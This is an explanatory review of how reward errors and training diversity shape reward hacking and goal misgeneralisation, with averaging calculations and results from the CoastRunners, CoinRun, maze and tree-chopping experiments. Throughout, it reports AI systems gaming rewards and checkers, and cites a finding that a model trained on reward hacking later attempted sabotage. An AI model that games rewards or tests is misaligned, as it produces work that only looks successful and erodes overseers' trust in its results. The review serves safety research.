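# How training diversity affects misgeneralisation from imperfect reward signals

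## What reward errors and training diversity are

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers have long used it for game-playing programs and robots, and AI companies now rely on it to improve language models at mathematics and programming. The scores are sometimes wrong. A game may award points for something other than winning, or a set of tests may accept a faulty program. Developers often train one system on many tasks, so they can hope that correct scores on the other tasks will outweigh the mistakes in one task's scores. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the kind of mistake and the kind of variety in the training.

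### Policies and rewards

A *policy* is the trained system, seen as a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the policy meets in training and how often each occurs. The *reward signal* is the score a behaviour gets in training, and the *intended reward* is the score it would get if the reward expressed exactly what the designers want. The *reward error* is the reward signal minus the intended reward, for a given behaviour in a given situation. Designers usually can't calculate this error, because if they could compute the intended reward, they would train on it.

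In a common recipe for training language models, the model writes several responses to one question. A *checker*, which is a program or another model, automatically gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, for instance by comparing the final answer with an answer key or by running the response against tests. The algorithm then makes responses with above-average reward for the group more likely and the others less likely. This calculation uses only the checker's reward, not the intended reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that the procedure therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong responses.

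### The boat that did not race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known reward error in an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that this score would reflect how well the agent raced well enough to train it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its laps to when they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

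In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) trace the failure to a badly designed shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are potential-based. Roughly, a potential-based reward depends only on the change in some value assigned to each position, so a boat that returns to where it started gains nothing overall, whereas the targets rewarded it on every lap.

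The lagoon is specific to CoastRunners, and another racing game would have its own scoring and its own loopholes, probably in different places. One of the three remedies in the OpenAI post is therefore to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for this one. Since a typical racing game is about finishing, the inferred reward might put finishing ahead of the quirks of CoastRunners. This is an early version of the idea that variety averages out reward errors, though OpenAI offered it only as a possibility and reported no experiment on it.

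The same post gives two ways the remedy could fail. First, if a neural network infers the reward, it may assign a high reward to some odd situations for no sensible reason. Second, an agent might train on many racing games in which driving off the road carries a small penalty, and then treat driving off the road as a minor matter in a new setting where the stakes are much higher. Adding more games of the same sort would only strengthen this wrong lesson, because averaging across training tasks keeps whatever they have in common, including the small penalty.

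### Two routes to a wrong goal

The boat is a case of *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that gets a high reward signal but would score low under the intended reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring itself is flawed. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. In the second, the scoring is reasonable, but the environment (the task together with the program that runs it) has bugs or gaps that let the agent skip the challenge. Designers fix flawed scoring by revising the reward and fix bugs by repairing the environment, although the line between the two groups is fuzzy because the reward and environment together define the task.

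A policy can also acquire a wrong goal when every reward in training was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training it was often partnered with a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and following the bot worked very well. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though it could observe the penalty it received at each wrong sphere. The training rewards had fitted both "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" equally well.

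This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that fitted the training situations but is not the intended one. "Follow the partner" is a *proxy goal*, one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a policy when its behaviour in some setting amounts to doing a certain task well, whether or not the policy represents the goal internally or desires it. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. They count that as an ordinary failure to generalise, because the agent no longer acted competently.

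The two routes are distinct in principle but can be hard to tell apart in a real system. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human ratings, once answered a question about shoplifting with detailed advice. Perhaps the raters had seen few harmful questions, and the model learned the goal "be informative" from ratings that were all correct. That would be goal misgeneralisation. But the raters were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such answers, which would be a reward error. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with each other, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

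The routes also overlap. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. If human raters reward answers based on their own false beliefs across many tasks, being convincing earns more reward than being truthful, so training reinforces the goal of being convincing. The reward error has then become a goal that the policy may pursue elsewhere, even where the reward is correct or absent. Ngo and colleagues expect a wider range of tasks to remove many accidental correlations with reward, but not all of them. For example, acquiring resources helps with so many tasks that variety might reinforce it.

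That argument is explicitly about future systems, but there is experimental evidence for one part of it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model which learned to hack rewards in real coding environments later attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors in other settings. Thezvi reproduces their abstract in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers had taught the model about reward hacking beforehand, so the experiment tells us more about the effects of hacking than about how readily it arises.

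### Kinds of reward error

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the damage from reward errors depends more on their structure than on how often they occur. This section names five kinds of error.

- A *random error*, given whether the answer is right, depends on neither the question nor anything in the response. Example: a checker that reverses one verdict in five by pure chance.
- A *persistent error* recurs every time the same behaviour appears on the same task. Example: three tests that all miss a certain bug, and so pass the same faulty program at every attempt.
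- A *triggerable error* follows from a property of the response that the policy can learn to produce. Example: a checker that accepts any response containing a certain word.
- An *idiosyncratic error* is peculiar to one task, environment or grader and has no connection with the errors in the others. Example: the lagoon in CoastRunners.
- A *shared error* favours the same kind of behaviour across many tasks, environments or graders. Example: raters who mark up confident answers whatever the subject.

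The definition of random error comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which contrasts random errors with errors that depend on the question and the response. A random error is as frequent at the end of training as at the start, because nothing the policy does affects it. A triggerable error can be very rare at first and then become more common as the policy learns to set it off. It can also become rarer. For example, if a checker rejects correct answers in a certain format, the policy can learn to use another format. Rejecting a correct answer is a *false negative*, and accepting a wrong one is a *false positive*.

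Persistence also matters because it determines whether repeated attempts at a task can average an error out. A random error varies between attempts, so it tends to average out, though researchers dispute how much of it training can absorb. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied test suites that accept the same wrong program every time, and describes such an error as a standing reward for that program on that task. More attempts at the task repeat the error, so only training on other tasks could outweigh it.

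Whether other tasks can help depends on how widely the error occurs, which the terms "idiosyncratic" and "shared" describe. The lagoon error was persistent, triggerable and idiosyncratic. A magic word that fools a checker is shared if every task uses that checker. Large training runs contain both kinds of error. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of language-model agents in 147 environments and audited the rewards throughout the run, merging 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The most widespread flaw, some form of the reference answer appearing in text that the agents could read, affected 60 environments. Another flaw, giving credit for tables of stored answers, needed fixing in only two. Looking for the answer in the feedback is rewarded in all 60 of those environments, so a policy seems unlikely to unlearn the habit just because there are many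 of them.

Zarov and colleagues also warn that some errors only look random. Technical failures sometimes gave a zero to work that deserved a higher score. The researchers found that these zeros were correlated with particular behaviour and so biased what the policy learned. For example, if a memory limit ends some attempts early, the zeros will fall mostly on approaches that need a lot of memory, whether or not they are correct.

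### Four things called diversity

"Diverse training", like "noisy reward", is an imprecise term. It can mean more instances of one task, more kinds of task, more graders, or more situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

Adding more problems of one kind and adding more kinds of task both make the training set larger, so they are easy to confuse. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) separates them by comparing 20,000 programming problems from one environment with 5,000 from each of four. On tests of the kind that the single environment had trained for, the model trained on four environments did slightly worse with one try per problem and better with ten. The experiment measured skill, not reward errors, but the same comparison matters for errors. If one checker grades all 20,000 problems, a flaw in it affects every one, however varied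 the problems are. If four environments have separately written checkers, the other three can at least partly counteract a flaw in one.

Using more graders means having several people or models score the same response and combining their scores. This can reduce the effect of one grader's peculiar taste. It does much less to correct mistakes that the graders share, which may be most of their mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, nine leading AI models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

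The last meaning of diversity, which doesn't involve averaging, is the share of training situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy for "go to the cheese". A maze with the cheese somewhere else is a *distinguishing situation*, a training situation in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one. If developers generate a million mazes, all with different walls, but the cheese is outside the corner in only one in ten thousand, a mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner loses at most a ten-thousandth of the available reward. Training that stops slightly short of perfect performance may therefore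 never correct the mouse, which needs a larger share of mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

Developers need to know which kind of training diversity will help, or have a method for finding it. Shah and colleagues, who found that more varied training corrected a misgeneralising agent in the platform game CoinRun, name this as the main difficulty, because developers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deploying the system. The reward also has to be reliable in the situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in these unusual situations. If the reward favours the proxy there, training on more of these situations will reinforce the proxy.

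We can now restate OpenAI's 2016 suggestion as a question that experiments can answer. When a policy trains under many different conditions with a reward signal that is sometimes wrong, which errors does each kind of variety cancel, and which remain and become the policy's goals?

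## When averaging cancels errors, and when it cannot

Variety could help in a simple case where a policy can either do what its designers intended or take a shortcut, and faces the same choice in every training environment. Under the intended reward, the intended behaviour scores 1 unit more than the shortcut in every environment. The reward signal adds an error to that gap, and the error varies between environments. If the error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit, it favours the shortcut by more than 1 unit in about 16% of environments, and there the shortcut earns more reward.

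A designer who trains the policy in only one environment therefore runs a 16% risk of rewarding the wrong behaviour. If the policy trains in many environments and behaves the same way in all of them, only the average gap matters. The risk then depends on how much averaging shrinks the errors.

### How much averaging shrinks the errors

Let N be the number of environments and s² the variance of each error, which is the square of its standard deviation. Let r be the correlation between the errors in any two environments. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors has two components: the N separate variances, and a covariance of r·s² for each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of environments. The mean is the sum divided by N, so its variance is the sum's variance divided by N²:

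variance of the mean error = [N·s² + N(N−1)·r·s²] / N² = s²(r + (1−r)/N)

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance is s²/N, which falls towards zero as N grows. With 25 environments, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The shortcut wins only if that average is at least five standard deviations in the wrong direction, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

If r is above 0, adding environments shrinks only the (1−r)/N term, so the variance never falls below r·s². With 25 environments and r = 0.2, the variance is 0.232 and the shortcut wins with probability 1.9%, which is more than 60,000 times the probability at r = 0.

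The *effective number* of independent errors is how many independent errors would have a mean with the same variance. It equals s² divided by the variance of the mean, which is N/(1+(N−1)r). At r = 0.2, 100 environments give an effective number of about 4.8, and adding more environments can never raise it above 5.

| Environments | Effective number at r = 0.2 | Shortcut wins, independent errors | Shortcut wins, r = 0.2 |
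|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| 25 | 4.3 | 3 in 10 million | 1.9% |
| 100 | 4.8 | practically never | 1.4% |
| Unlimited | 5 | never | 1.3% |

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same formula for a group of models that judge together. As the group grows, its joint accuracy approaches certainty if the models' errors are uncorrelated, and levels off otherwise. By this formula, the errors of the nine AI judges that were worth about two independent ones in Gupta and Joshi's survey would have a correlation of about 0.44.

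### What the correlation stands for

We can picture each correlated error as the sum of a shared part, which is the same in every environment and has variance r·s², and an idiosyncratic part, which is specific to one environment and has variance (1−r)·s². Averaging across environments removes only the idiosyncratic part.

The shared part is fixed once the designers have built their environments. The 1.3% in the last row of the table is the chance, before they start, that it will favour the shortcut by more than 1 unit. If it does, adding environments makes the shortcut more likely to win, because averaging shrinks the idiosyncratic errors that sometimes let the intended behaviour win. Suppose the shared part favours the shortcut by 1.2 units. The shortcut then wins in 59% of single environments, but with probability 87% when averaged over 25 environments and 99% over 100.

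Real environments are unlikely to be equally correlated. Suppose a company builds 25 environments from five templates, where environments from the same template have identical errors and the templates' errors are independent. The effective number of environments is then 5, and the shortcut wins with probability 1.3%. Building another 25 environments from the same templates would leave this probability unchanged, whereas using ten independent templates would cut it to 0.08%. The number of separately designed rewards is probably a better guide to how much averaging cancels errors than the number of environments, as long as the designers did not all make the same mistake.

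### A policy that recognises its environment

These calculations assume that the policy must use the same behaviour in every environment. A policy that can tell the environments apart could do what was intended in one and take the shortcut in another. Errors then don't cancel across environments, because the errors in one don't affect which behaviour earns more in another.

In the example, the shortcut earns more in 16% of environments. A policy that recognises each environment and maximises its reward there takes the shortcut in about 16% of them, whether there are 25 environments or 1,000. Correlation does not change the expected share, but it makes the actual share less predictable. At r = 0.2, a shared part that favours the shortcut by one standard deviation raises the share to 27%, and one that disfavours it by the same amount lowers the share to 5%.

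The training reward also favours such a policy. Where the shortcut earns more than the intended behaviour, it earns 0.53 units more on average. Averaged over all environments, the discriminating policy earns 0.08 units more than one that always behaves as intended, but 0.16 units less under the intended reward. A language model can often recognise an environment from its instructions, tools or file names, so discriminating may be easy for it.

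The reward signal favours the shortcut in 16% of cases, but training may not find all of them, because a policy has to try a behaviour before the reward can reinforce it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that in policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of well-rewarded outputs, reward errors hardly affect the outcome if they fall on outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. Some errors even help. If a mediocre output receives too low a reward, the policy may move past it sooner and reach better ones. But an error can also slow learning, even when it is too small to make a bad output score higher than a good one.

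Variety also helps when the total number of attempts is fixed, because more environments then mean fewer attempts in each, and so fewer chances to discover a shortcut that works only there. The intended behaviour, by contrast, gets practice in every environment. A developer who increases the training budget along with the number of environments loses this protection, because it depends on limited practice in each one.

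### Local exceptions in a new environment

Suppose training has produced a policy that generally does what was intended, but with some local exceptions. Research on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, offers a useful comparison for how the policy will behave in a new environment. Neural networks can fit every label in their training data, including wrong ones, and researchers have studied how much this harms performance on new examples.

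*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) distinguishes three outcomes of overfitting. For two-class problems, *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) defines them by the error rate on correctly labelled test data. Overfitting is benign if that rate approaches zero, tempered if it settles between zero and one half, and catastrophic if it approaches one half, which is no better than guessing. The 2022 paper reports that overfitting is tempered in many networks used in practice.

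How much a network has memorised does not determine which outcome occurs. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows that benign and tempered learners store the same amount of noise and differ only in how much that noise affects their predictions on new inputs. By analogy, two policies might take the same shortcuts in the same 16% of training environments and still behave differently in a new one.

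To see why in the example, suppose a policy handles a new environment by copying whatever earned the most reward in the most similar training environment. If errors are independent, it will take the shortcut in 16% of new environments, which is a tempered outcome. If it instead follows the majority among the five most similar training environments, the figure drops to about 3%. This restores averaging, but across neighbouring environments when the policy generalises. It works only to the extent that the neighbours' errors are independent, and environments that look alike may well share code or a checker. If all five neighbours reward the same shortcut, the policy will take it.

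The 2023 paper found that, for a simple kind of data, overfitting turned from tempered to benign as the number of input dimensions rose. That is mildly encouraging for systems with rich inputs, but these results concern fixed labelled examples and test data of the same kind as the training data, while goal misgeneralisation concerns situations that differ from training. Even a policy with benign exceptions still follows them in situations like those where it learned them. If a user's software project closely resembles a training environment where a shortcut earned reward, the policy may take that shortcut, even though it performed well on every unfamiliar test.

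### Errors with heavy tails

The variance formula also requires the errors to have a finite variance, which some distributions lack. The Cauchy distribution resembles a bell curve, but extreme values are so common in it that it has neither a mean nor a variance. The average of N independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single one. If the error in our gap followed a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1, the shortcut would win with probability 25% whether we averaged over one environment, 25 or a million.

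This happens because the largest error grows roughly in proportion to the number of environments, N, so dividing the total by N does not shrink its effect on the average. In training, this would mean that one environment with an extremely inflated reward could determine which behaviour scores highest overall.

A finite variance does not remove the problem entirely. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails but a finite variance, so we can scale it to a standard deviation of 1. The average of 25 independent errors then has a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as with normal errors. But the shortcut wins with a probability of roughly 4 in 10,000, over a thousand times more often than with normal errors, because one huge error can outweigh the results from the other 24 environments.

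*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard in training on human ratings. Developers usually train a reward model to predict the ratings, then train the policy on its scores while penalising KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting model. They hope that a policy that stays close to that model can't do much damage by exploiting reward errors.

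The paper treats the reward as true utility plus an error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose the policy assigns a total probability of c/t to outputs whose reward is above a high threshold t, where c can be any amount. These outputs add about c to the average reward. As t rises, they become rarer and the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the utility is light-tailed, this policy becomes no more useful than the starting model, however high its reward. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

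The same paper shows that if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets expected utility grow without limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors average zero, because errors that cancel over all outputs may not cancel over the ones that a policy selects for their reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Only outputs within 1 unit of the average utility have any reward error, and their errors average zero with a variance of 4. The reward is thus unbiased at every level of utility, and neither utility nor error is heavy-tailed. But as we select for increasingly high reward, the average utility of the selected outputs tends to zero, because middling outputs with a large positive error are far more common than excellent ones.

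The researchers tested whether reward scores are heavy-tailed in practice, using two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and 16,000 strings written by a language model with one of the two. The scores looked approximately normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one found 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.026 units of reward, with a large increase in divergence. This makes catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for these two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and the researchers doubt that the errors are independent of utility.

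A bounded reward rules out the extreme case, because a checker that returns only 0 or 1 cannot give one environment a million times the weight of another. Heavy tails are therefore mainly a concern where rewards are raw points, profits or unbounded model scores. Developers can clip such rewards, as is common in training on Atari games, but clipping can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one if its reward had a fixed minimum.

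### Mostly wrong labels and predictable raters

Whether errors cancel in real training depends on which of these assumptions hold. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that earlier work on robust reinforcement learning usually assumes that errors cancel, and argues that systematic bias in the source of the reward is a harder problem. A debate about human ratings involves the same disagreement, and one side relies on evidence from image classification.

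Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on images whose labels were mostly wrong. For handwritten digits, they added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About 10 of every 100 random labels are right by chance, so about 11 labels in 101 were correct, while each wrong digit had about 10. The best network still reached over 90% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. On small photographs in ten categories, with ten random labels per correct one, accuracy exceeded 85%.

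The suggested mechanism is the averaging described above. Training adjusts the network after each batch of examples. The adjustments from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. In the limit of an infinitely large batch, random labels weaken the useful signal without changing its direction. However, training needs more data as the proportion of random labels rises. With 10 random labels per clean one, the digit network needed 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed 10,000.

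The researchers also tried errors in which some wrong labels were much more common than others. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, performance stayed close to its level with purely random errors as long as the right label was slightly more common than any wrong one. It deteriorated when the most common wrong label became about as frequent as the right one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a result for errors spread evenly among the wrong labels. With K classes, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data accumulate, provided the probability of a wrong label is below (K−1)/K. For ten digits that limit is 90%, the point at which the right label stops being the most common.

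*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, applies the digit experiment to AI training. One character, Simplicia, asks why biased human ratings should lead to catastrophe if networks learn so well despite bad labels. Based on the experiment, she would expect a small loss of performance, but she admits that the experiment may not apply to the systems she is worried about.

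The usual reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The theory that best predicts their ratings therefore includes those errors. A system that learns from more ratings will predict the errors more accurately, and if it maximises the ratings, it will seek out cases where people overrate what it does.

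The label-noise and systematic-error arguments are compatible. The first assumes that raters usually prefer the right response on every kind of question the learner can recognise, while the second assumes only that they usually prefer the wrong one on at least one such kind. Suppose raters prefer the right response 70% of the time overall. If the rate is 70% on every kind of question, the errors cancel and a learner with enough data gets everything right. But the rate could also be 75% on nine-tenths of the kinds of question and 25% on the remaining tenth, which also averages 70%. A learner that can tell the kinds apart will then give the wrong response on that tenth, and more ratings will only make it do so more consistently.

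Rolnick and colleagues built the first assumption into their experiment. The wrong labels could depend on the digit shown but not on the particular image, and the right label was never less common than a wrong one. They also say that they studied errors without an adversary. This matters because an image classifier has no influence over which images it receives, while a policy writes the responses that raters score, so raters' errors can be triggerable. Experiments with noisy checkers can't settle the question about human raters, partly because random errors in a checker's verdicts aren't triggerable.

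Yudkowsky concludes that a system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people who gave them, but predictable errors alone do not establish this. The errors might be small, or training might stop well short of perfect maximisation. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written discussion of his claim, one participant asks why a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be so dangerous. The other agrees that slight errors are tolerable if the reward is approximately right everywhere, but thinks human ratings are far off in many situations. One of his milder examples is a day at a theme park, where queues might take up 95% of the time but only 30% of the memory. Asking more visitors afterwards would not correct that error, because they would all tend to forget the queues.

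The first participant then suggests that a trillion varied examples might specify a concept such as happiness in every respect that matters. The second accepts that a system could learn the concept but doubts the system would pursue it. If the training signal is a rating, he expects hard training to make the system aim at something close to the rating process. More examples would help only if the ratings were right in the cases that distinguish happiness from high ratings, where people are inclined to rate highly things they would not want on reflection.

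## Game experiments: which kind of variety corrects a wrong goal

When a correct reward fits two goals, variety has no reward errors to cancel, so it must correct a wrong goal in some other way. Researchers have mostly studied such cases in simple computer games, where a program can generate any number of levels and vary one feature while keeping the others fixed.

### The coin at the end of the level

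Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with program-generated levels. Procgen is designed to test agents on levels they have never seen, so an agent that only memorises a series of moves does badly. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

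The training levels had varied obstacles, enemies and layouts, but the coin was always in the same position. Getting the coin and running to the right therefore earned the same reward in every level, and adding more levels of the same kind could not distinguish the two goals. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and almost 100 million levels, their agents also ran to the end. Those agents scored nearly as well when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they touched it only by accident.

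When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000), the agents went for it far more often, and larger shares helped further. The two experiments differed in other ways, but these 2,000 levels had an effect that 100 million levels of the wrong kind did not.

The random levels also didn't have to include every possible coin position. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and agents trained this way could find coins throughout the level.

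A similar maze experiment gave a less encouraging result. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. In further experiments, they let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region around that corner, and made the region larger each time. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

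The two games may differ because following the proxy goal loses less reward in the maze than in CoinRun. If the region is small, a mouse that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese and can learn to look around once it arrives. This strategy earns nearly full reward in training but fails when the cheese is on the other side of the maze. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward unless it turns back. If this explanation is right, variety corrects a proxy goal quickly only where following the proxy loses a lot of reward.

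### Which wrong goal the agents had learned

The CoinRun agents' behaviour fits at least two proxies. They might have been running to the right, or heading for the wall that the coin always stood next to. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting agents pass through the end wall. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it carried on to the right.

The training algorithm also included a *critic*, which predicts future reward and guides the policy's learning. Its predictions were highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. One training run had thus produced two proxies, neither of which was the coin. This makes it harder for developers to design levels against a particular proxy, because a level that separates the coin from the wall may not separate it from running right.

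Sometimes the training levels fit more than one possible goal. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent had learned the wrong goal if the designers cared about shape, but the right one if they cared about colour. More mazes with yellow lines, however many, would have given the agent no further evidence about which they meant.

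The proxy can also be something useful for the intended goal. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it even tried to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such proxies are easier to learn because they give more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

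### More variety can make the wrong goal more effective

Variety also affects what the agent is able to do. Agents that train on too few levels tend to memorise moves that fail when anything changes, and an agent can't competently pursue the wrong goal in new levels unless its skills work there. Langosco and colleagues therefore list a diverse training environment as a likely precondition for goal misgeneralisation.

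Suppose a developer trains one CoinRun agent on ten levels and another on 100,000, always with the coin at the end. In a new level with the coin somewhere else, the first agent would probably fall into a pit. The second would avoid the pit and the enemies but run past the coin. The second agent would do much better on the usual test, which uses new levels with the coin still at the end, so that test wouldn't reveal that it hasn't learned to pursue the coin.

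A capable system can do more damage by pursuing the wrong goal than by breaking down, although the difference hardly matters for an agent in a game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that methods that make capabilities more robust without correcting the goal could make outcomes worse.

### Situations that come too late

A training run can also miss the decisive situation by stopping too early. Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. The agent can pick up shields, and when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, and then apples.

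In 25-step training games, monsters were almost always present, so an agent that always preferred shields did well. When tested in 200-step games, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which were now useless. They gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. Training on 100-step games almost entirely removed this fault. The longer games already contained stretches without monsters, so the fix didn't require a new kind of level.

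The agents in the short games had the information they needed, since apples earned them points and shields never did. But a preference for shields lowered their scores so little within 25 steps that training did not remove it.

In another game from Shah and colleagues, the agent had to become skilful before it met the situation that separated the right goal from the wrong one. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" fitted its experience equally well. Once it was skilful, it cut down every tree in most copies of the game and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back on bare land, it could not recover.

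The monster and tree experiments suggest that developers can't judge the variety of a training run from its starting conditions alone. A stronger policy reaches situations that a weaker one never did, and a goal that fitted the earlier situations may fail in the new ones.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "x + y − 3". In each one, the model asked for the values of the unknowns and then gave the answer. The numbers and letters varied, but every expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher could also handle expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question, as the model had in all ten examples.

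### How rare a distinguishing level can be

Developers who do include distinguishing situations need to know how many are enough. To study this mathematically, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. They call it *distinguishing* by a margin C if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible score for the intended goal. A level can therefore be distinguishing even if another policy that is best for the proxy does well on the intended goal. If walls cut off the corner of a maze, for example, every policy is equally good at reaching the corner, including one that happens to fetch the cheese.

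Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. Scores run from 0 to 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it stops at some policy whose average score is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and scores more than β × C below the best after deployment.

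Suppose 1% of the training mazes have their cheese away from the corner, and training stops once a policy's average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. The best possible average is 1, which a policy gets by fetching the cheese in every maze. A policy that always goes to the corner scores 1 in 99% of mazes and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.99 and training may stop there. If 95% of mazes after deployment have their cheese elsewhere, the corner policy's average falls to 0.05.

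If the developer raises the share to 5%, the corner policy's training average drops to 0.95, which is outside the tolerance. Training must then improve on it, but a policy could still ignore the cheese in two-fifths of the distinguishing mazes, because these make up only 2% of all training mazes. In general, if training and deployment draw on the same kinds of distinguishing maze, the average loss in those mazes can be as large as ε/α, the tolerance divided by the share, which is 0.2 for a share of 10%. Adding distinguishing mazes therefore gradually reduces how much a policy can lose in them by pursuing a wrong goal.

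The theorem shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not how likely it is. A policy that fetches the cheese everywhere also lies within the tolerance. Whether training produces this policy or one that misgeneralises depends on which is easier for the network to learn, and the theorem doesn't account for that.

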